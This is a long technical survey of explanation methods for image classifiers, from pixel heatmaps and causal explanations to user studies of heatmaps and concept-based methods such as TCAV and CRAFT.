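The effect of removing an object can differ from the sum of the effects of removing each of its pixels alone. The three-pixel classifier, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(1 − x₃), gives the image (1, 1, 0) a score of 1.5. Turning either pixel of the bright stroke black leaves the score unchanged, but turning both black lowers it by 1. Someone who tested the pixels one at a time would conclude that the stroke had no effect.

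Integrated gradients and SHAP only partly solve this. With a black reference, they give each stroke pixel 0.5, which adds up to the correct total, but the sum is guaranteed to be right only over the full set of pixels that differ from the reference. Suppose a stroke has three pixels and any one of them is enough for a score of 1. Each gets 1/3, so a reader would expect the score to fall by 2/3 without the first two. It wouldn't fall at all, because the third pixel is still there. The same could happen with a dog's two ears if its snout is enough for the network to recognise it.

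Chockler and Halpern use an election to distinguish sufficient causes from necessary ones. Three people can each vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. If all three vote for the candidate, each vote is sufficient, but the result would have changed only if all three had abstained. In the toy image, either stroke pixel is sufficient to keep the score at 1.5, but only the two together are necessary. A photograph of a cat likewise has several explanations, such as its ears and nose, or its tail and hind paws. Any of these may be enough for the label "cat", and a heatmap that merges them can't show that they are alternatives.

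Hiding a superpixel that covers the whole stroke avoids this problem, but not every property of an object can be hidden separately in this way. Suppose a brindle dog's flank fills 100 by 100 pixels and we want to know whether its stripes matter. We would have to lighten several thousand dark pixels at once and leave the light ones between them unchanged. Lightening any one of those pixels alone is unlikely to affect the score noticeably. A grey patch over the flank would remove the stripes, but also the fur and the dog's outline, so losing those could have caused any fall in the score.

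### Patterns that people don't notice

Everything so far assumes that the network uses something a person could name, even if a heatmap fails to name it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give evidence that networks also use patterns that people don't see. They define a feature as any function g that turns an image x into a number. With y = 1 for one class and y = −1 for the other, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

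average of y × g(x) > 0

It is robust if this remains true after an adversary has made the worst small change δ to every image:

average of the lowest possible y × g(x + δ) > 0

Ears and tails should pass both tests, but a faint pattern spread over the whole picture may pass only the first. Suppose a network multiplies each of an image's 50,176 pixels by a weight of 1 or −1 and adds the results. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in the direction of its weight, nobody would notice the pattern in the photograph, but the score would rise by about 502. Turning one pixel from black to white would change the score by 1.

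To test whether such patterns carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly, until an ordinary network classifies the image as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on a whole set of such images, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

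The new network did well on the ordinary images. When the researchers chose the new labels at random, the visible content of the training images was almost unrelated to their labels, so the network must have learned from the slight changes. Those changes must have contained patterns that real cats also have.

Several research groups, some of them sceptical at first, have replicated and extended this result, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). The paper also mentions altered images that fooled people who saw them only briefly, so the line between what networks and people can perceive may be less sharp than the experiment suggests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns are useful beyond supervised learning (training on labelled examples). That is a serious question about how real the patterns are, but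 it makes little difference to heatmaps, because most classifiers that people want to explain learned from labels.

So even a perfectly faithful map may show nothing recognisable. In the example with weights of 1 and −1, it would be a speckle of positive and negative values over the entire photograph. A smoother map might be worse, because readers who see a highlight on a dog's ear could think the network recognised an ear, when it may have used a faint texture there.

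Ilyas and colleagues conclude that methods which force an explanation to look sensible hide some of the patterns the network uses. They argue that an explanation can be both readable and faithful only if training has first stopped the network from relying on those patterns. This would help explain why adversarially trained networks have cleaner gradient maps. The experiment shows that these patterns are sufficient for good accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much they contribute to any one prediction.

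### Pixels as causes of the output

Pixels are causes of an image classifier's output, and none of these arguments shows otherwise. In the usual definition, X is a cause of Y if intervening to change X would change Y. A classifier computes its output only from the pixels, so they cause it by this definition.

Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions as causal effects, and describe the results of most methods, including all gradient methods, as associations relative to a reference. The warning is sensible for questions about the world outside the model but too strong for questions about the model itself, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny intervention on a pixel, and occlusion is a large intervention on many pixels.

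*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) builds a method on this kind of causation. It defines an explanation as a smallest sufficient set of pixels. The network still gives its original label when everything outside the set is masked, and no smaller part of the set would be enough. A pixel's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation contains it.

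Suppose the toy classifier assigns its class whenever the score is at least 1. With black as the mask, pixel 1 alone is an explanation of the label for (1, 1, 0), and so is pixel 2 alone. The responsibilities are therefore (1, 1, 0), which show that either pixel is enough more clearly than an attribution of (0.5, 0.5, 0) does. But if the mask is white, the fully masked image scores 1 and gets the label, so the explanation is the empty set. The choice of fill matters here as much as it does for LIME and SHAP.

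Finding the exact answer for a photograph would take far too long, so the researchers' program, ReX, approximates it. It divides the image into four random rectangles and tests which combinations preserve the label. It then divides the important rectangles in the same way, repeats the process from other random divisions and averages the results. Finally, it adds pixels to a masked image, starting with the most responsible, until the label returns. The explanations covered 3% to 5% of the image on average. In one photograph of a bus whose middle was hidden, the area around the rear tyre was enough for the label "bus", but the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one.

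Anyone with access to the classifier can check this result by running it on the tyre alone, a kind of check that most heatmaps don't offer. However, the network may not have relied on the tyre when the whole bus was visible, even though the tyre is enough when 95% of the picture is missing. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) extends the approach to necessary sets as well as sufficient ones. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes that an attribution map may keep highlighting a cue after its location is no longer enough to control the prediction, which is a reason to test the highlighted region by changing it.

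ReX treats pixels as independent, meaning that changing one doesn't change the others. This seems wrong for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are nearly always alike. Chockler and colleagues reply that a classifier works on data, not on what the data represent. Painting over one pixel leaves the rest of the file unchanged, however closely the pixels are correlated. In the earlier paper, Chockler and Halpern were less sure, and thought there might be causal connections between pixels that explanations should take into account.

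The defence holds for the image file but not for the scene. If someone takes a lamp out of a room and photographs the room again, the wall behind the lamp appears, the lamp's shadow disappears and the whole picture gets darker. Asking about the lamp means asking about all of these changes together.

### Things in the scene as causes

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, start from the scene. Objects, lighting and the camera produce the image, and the image produces the output. They agree that the pixels of a given image fully determine the output, but they want to know how the output would change if a concept, such as a car, were present or absent. With do(C = 1) for putting the concept into the scene and do(C = 0) for taking it out, they define

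CaCE = average output under do(C = 1) − average output under do(C = 0)

The "do" matters because things that occur together are easily confused. Suppose most photographs of bicycles in a training set also contain cars. The "bicycle" score will then be higher, on average, in photographs with cars. But if the score stays the same when we edit the cars out, the classifier doesn't use them.

Goyal and colleagues demonstrated this with pictures of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The researchers then changed only the colour of each test bar. With enough training data, the network's answers stayed the same, so the causal effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a concept method that relies on correlations, still gave colour the maximum score. A heatmap that highlights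 the bar couldn't have shown whether its colour or its direction mattered, but changing the colour alone did.

For the toy image, the two approaches answer different questions:

| Question | Intervention | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which pixels are enough for the label? | Mask all the others | Pixel 1 alone, or pixel 2 alone |
| Which pixels does the label need? | Mask sets of pixels until the label changes | Pixels 1 and 2 together |
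| What difference does the stroke make? | Take the stroke out of the scene | It adds 1 to the score |

People usually have the last question in mind, but it is the hardest to answer for a photograph. Goyal and colleagues point out that pixels are trivial to change but have far too many combinations to try, while there are only a few concepts to try but changing one requires a new picture that is otherwise identical. To test whether a "doctor" classifier relies on the doctor being male, one would need the same scene with a woman in the same clothes and position.

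They used a generative model to produce such pairs of pictures. The model learns from photographs in which some concepts tend to appear together, so it may add a car when asked for a bicycle, and they accept that their method reduces this problem without removing it. The result also depends on what "absent" means, as it does with pixels. In the toy example, replacing the stroke with black lowers the score by 1, but dimming both pixels to 0.5 doesn't change it, because together they still reach the cap.

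Concepts can also influence one another. CaCE changes one concept and holds the others fixed, which isn't always possible because some concepts exclude each other. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) instead add a causal model of the concepts, so that making a face older, for example, could also turn its hair grey. They then calculate the probability that adding a concept would be enough to produce a given prediction, for an image that currently has neither. The result depends on the accuracy of the causal model, which somebody has to supply.

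The causes of a prediction differ from the causes of the fact predicted. The pixels of an X-ray always cause the network's answer, but they don't cause the patient's pneumonia, which itself causes some of the pixels. A pixel explanation can therefore describe the network correctly and still reveal nothing about the disease.

Sometimes the choice between pixels and concepts hardly matters. A hospital's marker sits in one corner of the X-ray, covers whatever is behind it and casts no shadow, so painting over its pixels is almost the same as taking the X-ray without it. A cloudy patch in the lung is harder to remove, because you have to decide what that patient's healthy lung would have looked like.

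## What people learn from heatmaps

Even if a heatmap marks only a location, it can help a person find the cause of a prediction. The best-known example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues made it flawed on purpose by training it on 20 photographs in which all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did. It therefore predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

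"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes an experiment with 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions from a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

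| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. The two mistakes were also a strong hint, since 12 students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation.

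Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a shortcut that nobody had deliberately added to the data. They used heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. In horse photographs, the maps for a neural network highlighted the horse and its rider, while the maps for an older type of classifier, which uses statistics of small image patches, highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there that named their source.

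The researchers then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" decision but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The heatmap led the researchers to suspect the tag, and the edits confirmed that the older classifier relied on it. But they were experts examining maps from their own method, so the case doesn't show how often other people would notice such a tag.

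### Predicting the classifier's answers

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answer for a new image. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used this idea to test heatmaps with crowd workers. Each participant studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times. One group saw only the photographs and answers. Six groups also saw heatmaps, with a different method for each group. A control group instead saw maps of eye-catching areas, made by a program that didn't use the classifier. Nobody saw heatmaps for the new photographs.

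Each of the three tasks had about 240 participants. The first repeated the husky and wolf problem. Another used leaves from two plant families that a layperson can't tell apart by shape. The last used kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard ImageNet network often confuses. The table gives each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without maps, so 1 means no benefit.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
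|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

By the last round of the husky task, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the answers, against 62.9% for people without maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. These results are better evidence than those of the LIME experiment, because different people took part in each condition and the control maps gave no benefit. For the leaves, the gains were smaller, and only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly. No method helped with the foxes.

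Colin and colleagues suggest that the fox maps failed because they show which parts of an image matter but not what about those parts matters. Across the three tasks, maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways. The wolf classifier followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence, while the fox network may not follow any rule that people could learn from 15 examples.

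Methods that did well on the deletion test were no more useful to people than other methods, and if anything were slightly less useful. A map can score well on that test without giving people a rule they can apply to the next photograph.

### Catching mistakes

In practice, people more often have to decide whether to accept a classifier's answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave 320 online participants this task. Each judged 30 labels from a ResNet-34 as right or wrong, knowing how confident the network was. Some also saw a heatmap, and another group saw three similar training photographs from the predicted class. One of the heatmap methods, extremal perturbation, searches for the fixed-size set of pixels that gives the class the highest score.

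| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the similar photographs helped people more than Grad-CAM did, and the heatmap methods did not differ significantly in how much they helped. On dog breeds, extremal perturbation and the similar photographs both made people significantly worse, while Grad-CAM had no significant effect.

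These accuracies are worse than they look, because only a third of the images had correct labels. The researchers used equal numbers of correctly classified photographs, misclassified photographs and adversarial images, which they had altered slightly to fool the network. Someone who rejected every label would have been correct about 67% of the time, which is better than any group did on dog breeds.

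Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered photographs in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time, and people who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time. People with heatmaps did 6 to 8 percentage points better than the rule. This includes people whose maps came from an object detector that ignored the classifier, so much of the benefit may not come from explaining the network. That group also rejected labels more often, which helps when the network is wrong.

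For dog breeds, the confidence rule was right 81.1% of the time, and only people who were shown similar photographs did better, at 82.9%. Most laypeople can't tell whether a highlighted muzzle belongs to the right breed.

Heatmaps did no better in a small follow-up with machine learning researchers. On ImageNet, five researchers using Grad-CAM scored 68.0%, and six using similar photographs scored 76.7%.

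Heatmaps can also make wrong answers convincing. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each. Participants who saw bird predictions with Grad-CAM maps believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. For ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

In another task, people saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible bird species, without the names, and chose the one they thought was correct. Guessing would give 25%. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. When asked which species the network had chosen, they answered correctly 69.2% of the time when it was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. So people did learn something about the network's preference from the maps, even when that preference was mistaken. They would have needed to know about birds to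 recognize the mistake, and Kim and colleagues had picked birds because most participants would not have that knowledge.

Participants still valued the explanations enough that they would use a model without them only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. The students who rated gradient maps for Bhusal and colleagues likewise trusted the less accurate networks more.

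### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A developer who already suspects a hospital's marker can paint over it and run the classifier again. A heatmap would be more valuable if it exposed shortcuts that nobody had thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants examined dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a shortcut, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each for use. The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings:

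| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (scores for named concepts) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing else | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led people who hadn't been warned to reject the shortcut models. This slightly understates SmoothGrad's effect, because people who saw its maps rated the shortcut models a point lower than the sound ones, and people who saw only predictions didn't. But the SmoothGrad group's median rating for the shortcut models was still 3, the middle of the scale, which would hardly stop anyone from using them. Only TCAV, combined with a warning, brought the median below 3.

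A heatmap can also highlight a shortcut that the network doesn't use. Adebayo and colleagues put a tag on images and measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For SmoothGrad on dog photographs, the similarity was 0.76 when the network relied on the tag and 0.73 when it didn't. On knee X-rays, it was 0.49 and 0.48. The gap was wider on hand X-rays, at 0.66 and 0.53. A highlight alone is not reliable evidence that a network uses a shortcut, which is why Lapuschkin and colleagues' edits to the photographs matter.

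*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more encouraging. Its title suggests that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. However, it evaluates the explanation methods rather than the people who read their output. A difference between two sets of heatmaps does little to help a developer who has only one network and doesn't know what to look for.

Heatmaps are better suited to finding cues like snow and source tags, which are visible and occupy a definite part of the picture. Blur is harder to identify because, if a network relies on a blurred background, even a perfect heatmap can only highlight the background, and a reader would probably suspect the grass or the sofa there. Adebayo and colleagues found that the heatmaps couldn't reliably reveal a background blur even to someone who was testing for it. A tint over the whole picture has no specific location for a heatmap to highlight.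 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists colour casts and background textures as features that are hard or impossible to detect by inspecting heatmaps.

A person who suspects a shortcut also knows which images to inspect. Someone who looked at ten horse photographs at random would miss the tag about 11% of the time if it were in a fifth of them, and about 90% of the time if it were in only 1%.

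Sometimes a network makes a mistake because the shortcut it learned is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes a network that learned to tell sheep from cows largely by an artificial patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM couldn't highlight the missing patch in those photographs, so the researchers had to look at the training images instead.

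People don't always need a warning, though. In the husky and wolf experiments, participants worked out for themselves that the classifier relied on snow, but the researchers had chosen photographs that made this easier. In Colin and colleagues' version, the classifier had mislabelled half the photographs. A developer testing an accurate network would see far fewer mistakes.

Looking for patterns across a whole data set can help. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a clustering program, SpRAy, to group the heatmaps of many images by similarity. For the older classifier's horse photographs, it found four groups:

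- the horse and its rider
- the tag in upright pictures
- the tag in wide pictures
- hurdles and other signs of horse riding

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The researchers had padded the photographs to make them square, and the network partly recognised aeroplanes by the plain blue padding at the edges. They had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the shortcut.

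SpRAy can also group attributions from a deeper layer, where features that overlap in the picture, such as a texture and a tint, may be separate. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of different networks. With both methods, a person still has to work out what the pattern means.

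### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

Medical researchers often check a heatmap by comparing it with an expert's markings. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a study, led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta, that tested seven saliency methods this way on chest X-rays showing ten conditions. Two radiologists outlined the signs of each condition as the reference, and three others drew their own outlines to show how well radiologists agree with one another.

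Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but it overlapped with the reference 24% less than the second group of radiologists did, averaged over the ten conditions. Its brightest pixel fell inside the reference outline 29% less often than the point those radiologists chose. Compared with the radiologists' overlap, Grad-CAM's ranged from 76% lower for lung lesions to more than twice as high for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

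The maps did worst on signs that were small or had complex shapes, partly because the maps have low resolution. If a network relies on the right lesion, but the highlight covers both the lesion and a surrounding area three times as large, the usual measure of overlap would be only 0.25. This measure divides the area the two shapes share by the area covered by either shape.

The study's most puzzling result was for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The network detected them very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the brightest pixel in the Grad-CAM heatmap was on the device in only about 36% of cases. Either Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place or the network relied on something else in the image. The researchers acknowledge they can't easily tell which.

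Agreement with an expert is therefore different from faithfulness, as a network that could use either a lesion or a hospital's marker shows:

| | Map highlights the lesion | Map highlights the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the lesion | Faithful, looks right | Unfaithful, looks wrong |
| Network uses the marker | Unfaithful, looks right | Faithful, looks wrong |

A radiologist can see whether a map highlights the lesion or the marker, but not which of them the network relies on. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) warns that people may therefore reject a map that correctly shows the network using a shortcut. Accepting an incorrect map is more dangerous, because a map that wrongly highlights the lesion would reassure people about a network that relies on the marker.

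One way to reduce the ambiguity is to build a network whose map follows directly from how it works. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a network that classifies each patch of a chest X-ray separately and combines the results. It detected the same ten conditions about as well as an ordinary network, scoring 0.907 against 0.908 on the scale used above. If the patches it relies on lie outside a radiologist's outline, the fault is more likely to be in the network than in the map.

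Ratings by clinicians have the same limitation as outlines. In *PulmoX-Net*, a clinician review of 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays gave an average plausibility rating of 4.39 out of 5, although 9% of the maps highlighted visible artefacts. All 100 maps came from correct predictions, so the review did not test whether a map would warn a doctor of a wrong one.

### Why the results conflict

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about 25%. Some of the improvement may have come from having already seen the images, since they always read them without heatmaps first. The size of the benefit from heatmaps is uncertain because the study had only three readers and no group that read the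 images twice without heatmaps.

Still, a heatmap might help a radiologist more than a layperson judging dog breeds, because small tumours are hard to find and a radiologist who looks at the right spot can often judge what is there. The layperson has trouble identifying the breed, not finding the dog, so the heatmap highlights something they have already seen. Highlights may be even easier to use in text, because a highlighted word needs no further interpretation. Nguyen and colleagues cite several experiments in which highlighted words helped people classify text.

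Recent studies also measure different things, so they could reach opposite verdicts on the same heatmap:

- In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at heatmaps of photographs with at least two objects and said which object the model was focusing on. This tests whether people can read the map, in the favourable case where the possible answers are in different places.
- In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants classified a photograph from a heatmap and a partly masked copy, with the visible area held equal across four methods. This tests whether the highlighted region is enough for a person, which may differ from what is enough for the network.
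- For *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the relevant parts of paintings themselves, then ranked seven heatmaps by how well they matched. This tests agreement, so a map that faithfully showed a shortcut would rank low.

A heatmap's colours may affect what people learn from it. *See What I Mean?* (2025) describes a survey that showed people heatmaps in several colour schemes. It treats noticing the highlight, interpreting it and drawing a conclusion about the model as separate steps. A participant can fail at any of these steps, so a low score in a user study doesn't by itself show that the heatmap was wrong.

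## Explaining by concepts instead of pixels

Concept-based explanations score properties such as stripes, wheels or a sepia tint instead of pixels, so they can test for causes that have no specific location in the image. Most look for these properties in the activations of a hidden layer, which are the numbers its units output for a given image.

### TCAV

TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", measures how a class score responds to a concept that the user chooses. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", a user would:

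1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images. In one of the paper's tests, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one hidden layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept vector v.
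4. For each zebra photograph x, calculate how fast the zebra score rises when the activations move slightly in the direction of v.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which this number is positive.

With f(x) for the activations and h for the part of the network that turns them into the zebra score, the number in step 4 is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Any set of images produces some direction, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. For zebras in GoogLeNet, "dotted" got a high score at one layer, but they discarded the result because it failed this test.

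The final score does not depend on the size of the effect. Suppose one concept has a derivative of 0.001 on every photograph of a class, and another has a derivative of 5 on 60% of them and −1 on the rest. Their TCAV scores are 1 and 0.6, so the concept with almost no effect ranks higher.

TCAV can still give useful leads. For a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, TCAV gave a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 a high score for grade 1. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor who advised the researchers wanted it to rely less on these aneurysms.

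### Pictures with captions

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions, then tested them on photographs without captions. A network that still did well must have used the picture. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but some relied more on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched these results.

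The researchers then showed 50 crowd workers heatmaps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and asked how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. People answered correctly only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

This should have been an easy case for heatmaps, because the caption and the object are in different places and people only had to compare two locations. The experiment is good evidence that these heatmaps misled people, but it doesn't measure how well people would have done with TCAV, because nobody in it saw TCAV scores.

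### Finding concepts without labels

With TCAV, the user has to supply the concepts. Other methods extract concepts from the network's activations, then mark where each one occurs in the image.

Concept relevance propagation, from Achtibat and colleagues, modifies layer-wise relevance propagation. Its simplest version treats each channel of a convolutional layer as one concept. The backward pass keeps the relevance of one chosen channel, sets the relevance of the layer's other channels to zero, and continues to the pixels. This gives a heatmap whose values add up to the chosen channel's contribution to the class score. To show what the channel responds to, the method displays the images in which the channel contributed most to the class. For the woodpecker whose ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, the most relevant concept was a dotted texture, which the concept heatmaps placed on the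 bird's body.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on crowd workers, with 25 people for each type of explanation. The workers had to decide whether a thick black border around an image had influenced a network. These are some of the results:

| Explanation | Correct when the network used the border | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
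| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The workers who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing but were the most confident. Those who saw concept explanations rated them the least clear. The workers knew which shortcut to look for, so the study doesn't show whether concept explanations would reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects.

CRAFT takes its concepts from combinations of channels. As Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) explain in *CRAFT*, it collects the images that a network assigns to one class, cuts them into crops and records the activations A of each crop. It then approximates A as a product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

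A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Because neither matrix has negative entries, concepts can only add to one another, which tends to produce recognisable parts. For "chain saw", the researchers identified the concepts as the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. CRAFT can also draw a heatmap for each concept. When a network labelled an astronaut on the moon "shovel", the two most influential concepts seemed to be dirt and the ski trousers that people wear to clear snow.

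*CRAFT* repeats the experiment in which Colin and colleagues asked people to predict a classifier's answers. The table again gives accuracy relative to that of people who saw no explanations. ACE is an older method that groups similar image segments into concepts and ranks the concepts with TCAV.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
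| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best ordinary heatmap | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

Concepts helped a great deal with the huskies, especially when heatmaps showed where the concepts were. With the leaves, CRAFT was barely better than a plain gradient map. With the foxes, people who saw concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation. Colin and colleagues had suggested that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which part of an image matters but not what about it matters. CRAFT is meant to show what matters and failed too, so either their account is incomplete or CRAFT's concepts missed what the fox network uses.

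### Attribution again, with concepts as the features

Once a method has found its concepts, it still has to estimate how much each one mattered. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that this is the attribution problem again, with concepts in place of pixels. TCAV uses the gradient for this step, and Fel and colleagues adapted seven other attribution methods to concepts, including integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and occlusion. Shapley values could be adapted the same way, with the concepts as participants.

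Suppose the three-pixel classifier's hidden layer has one unit for the bright stroke, s = x₁ + x₂, and one for the dark pixel, d = 1 − x₃. The score is then min(1, s) + 0.5d. For the image (1, 1, 0), s = 2 and d = 1.

| Method | Stroke | Dark pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, as in TCAV | 0 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion, setting one concept to zero | 1 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients or SHAP, both concepts zero as reference | 1 | 0.5 |
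| The same, black image as reference | 1 | 0 |
| The same, white image as reference | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sobol index, as in CRAFT | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Occlusion now detects the stroke, which it missed when it covered one pixel at a time. But saturation is still a problem for the gradient. If every image of the class has a full stroke, the stroke's TCAV score is zero, even though removing the stroke would lower the class score by 1.

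The choice of reference also still matters. Setting both concepts to zero represents "nothing there" more naturally than a black or white image does, because neither concept is then present. In this example, it corresponds to the image (0, 0, 1). In a real network, though, setting "fur" to zero in the activations for a dog may produce a combination of activations that no photograph would, which is the same problem as an off-distribution image.

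CRAFT multiplies each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, then uses a Sobol index to measure how much of the variation in the class score involves that concept. The index has no sign, so a concept that lowers the score can look as important as one that raises it.

In the last layer before the class scores, the choice of attribution method matters less, because each score is a weighted sum of the activations. Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove that for this layer, integrated gradients, gradient times input, occlusion and RISE all rank concepts in the best possible order by deletion and insertion tests. Those tests remove a concept by setting it to zero, so the theorem assumes zero as the reference value.

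### Sparse features inside the network

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers also use to study language models, learn a much larger set of concepts. They rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a long dictionary. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used dictionaries of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts and allowed only 8, 16 or 32 to be active at each position in the image. All classes share the same dictionary, so "wheel" can contribute to both "school bus" and "police van".

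FaCT places the autoencoder inside the classifier. The later layers receive only the activations rebuilt from the concepts, so no information can bypass them. The network also uses B-cos layers, which have no constants and scale each weighted sum by how closely the input lines up with the weights. For any one image, the whole network therefore acts as a weighted sum, and two totals are exact:

- The concepts' contributions add up to the class score.
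- The pixels' contributions to a concept add up to that concept's activation.

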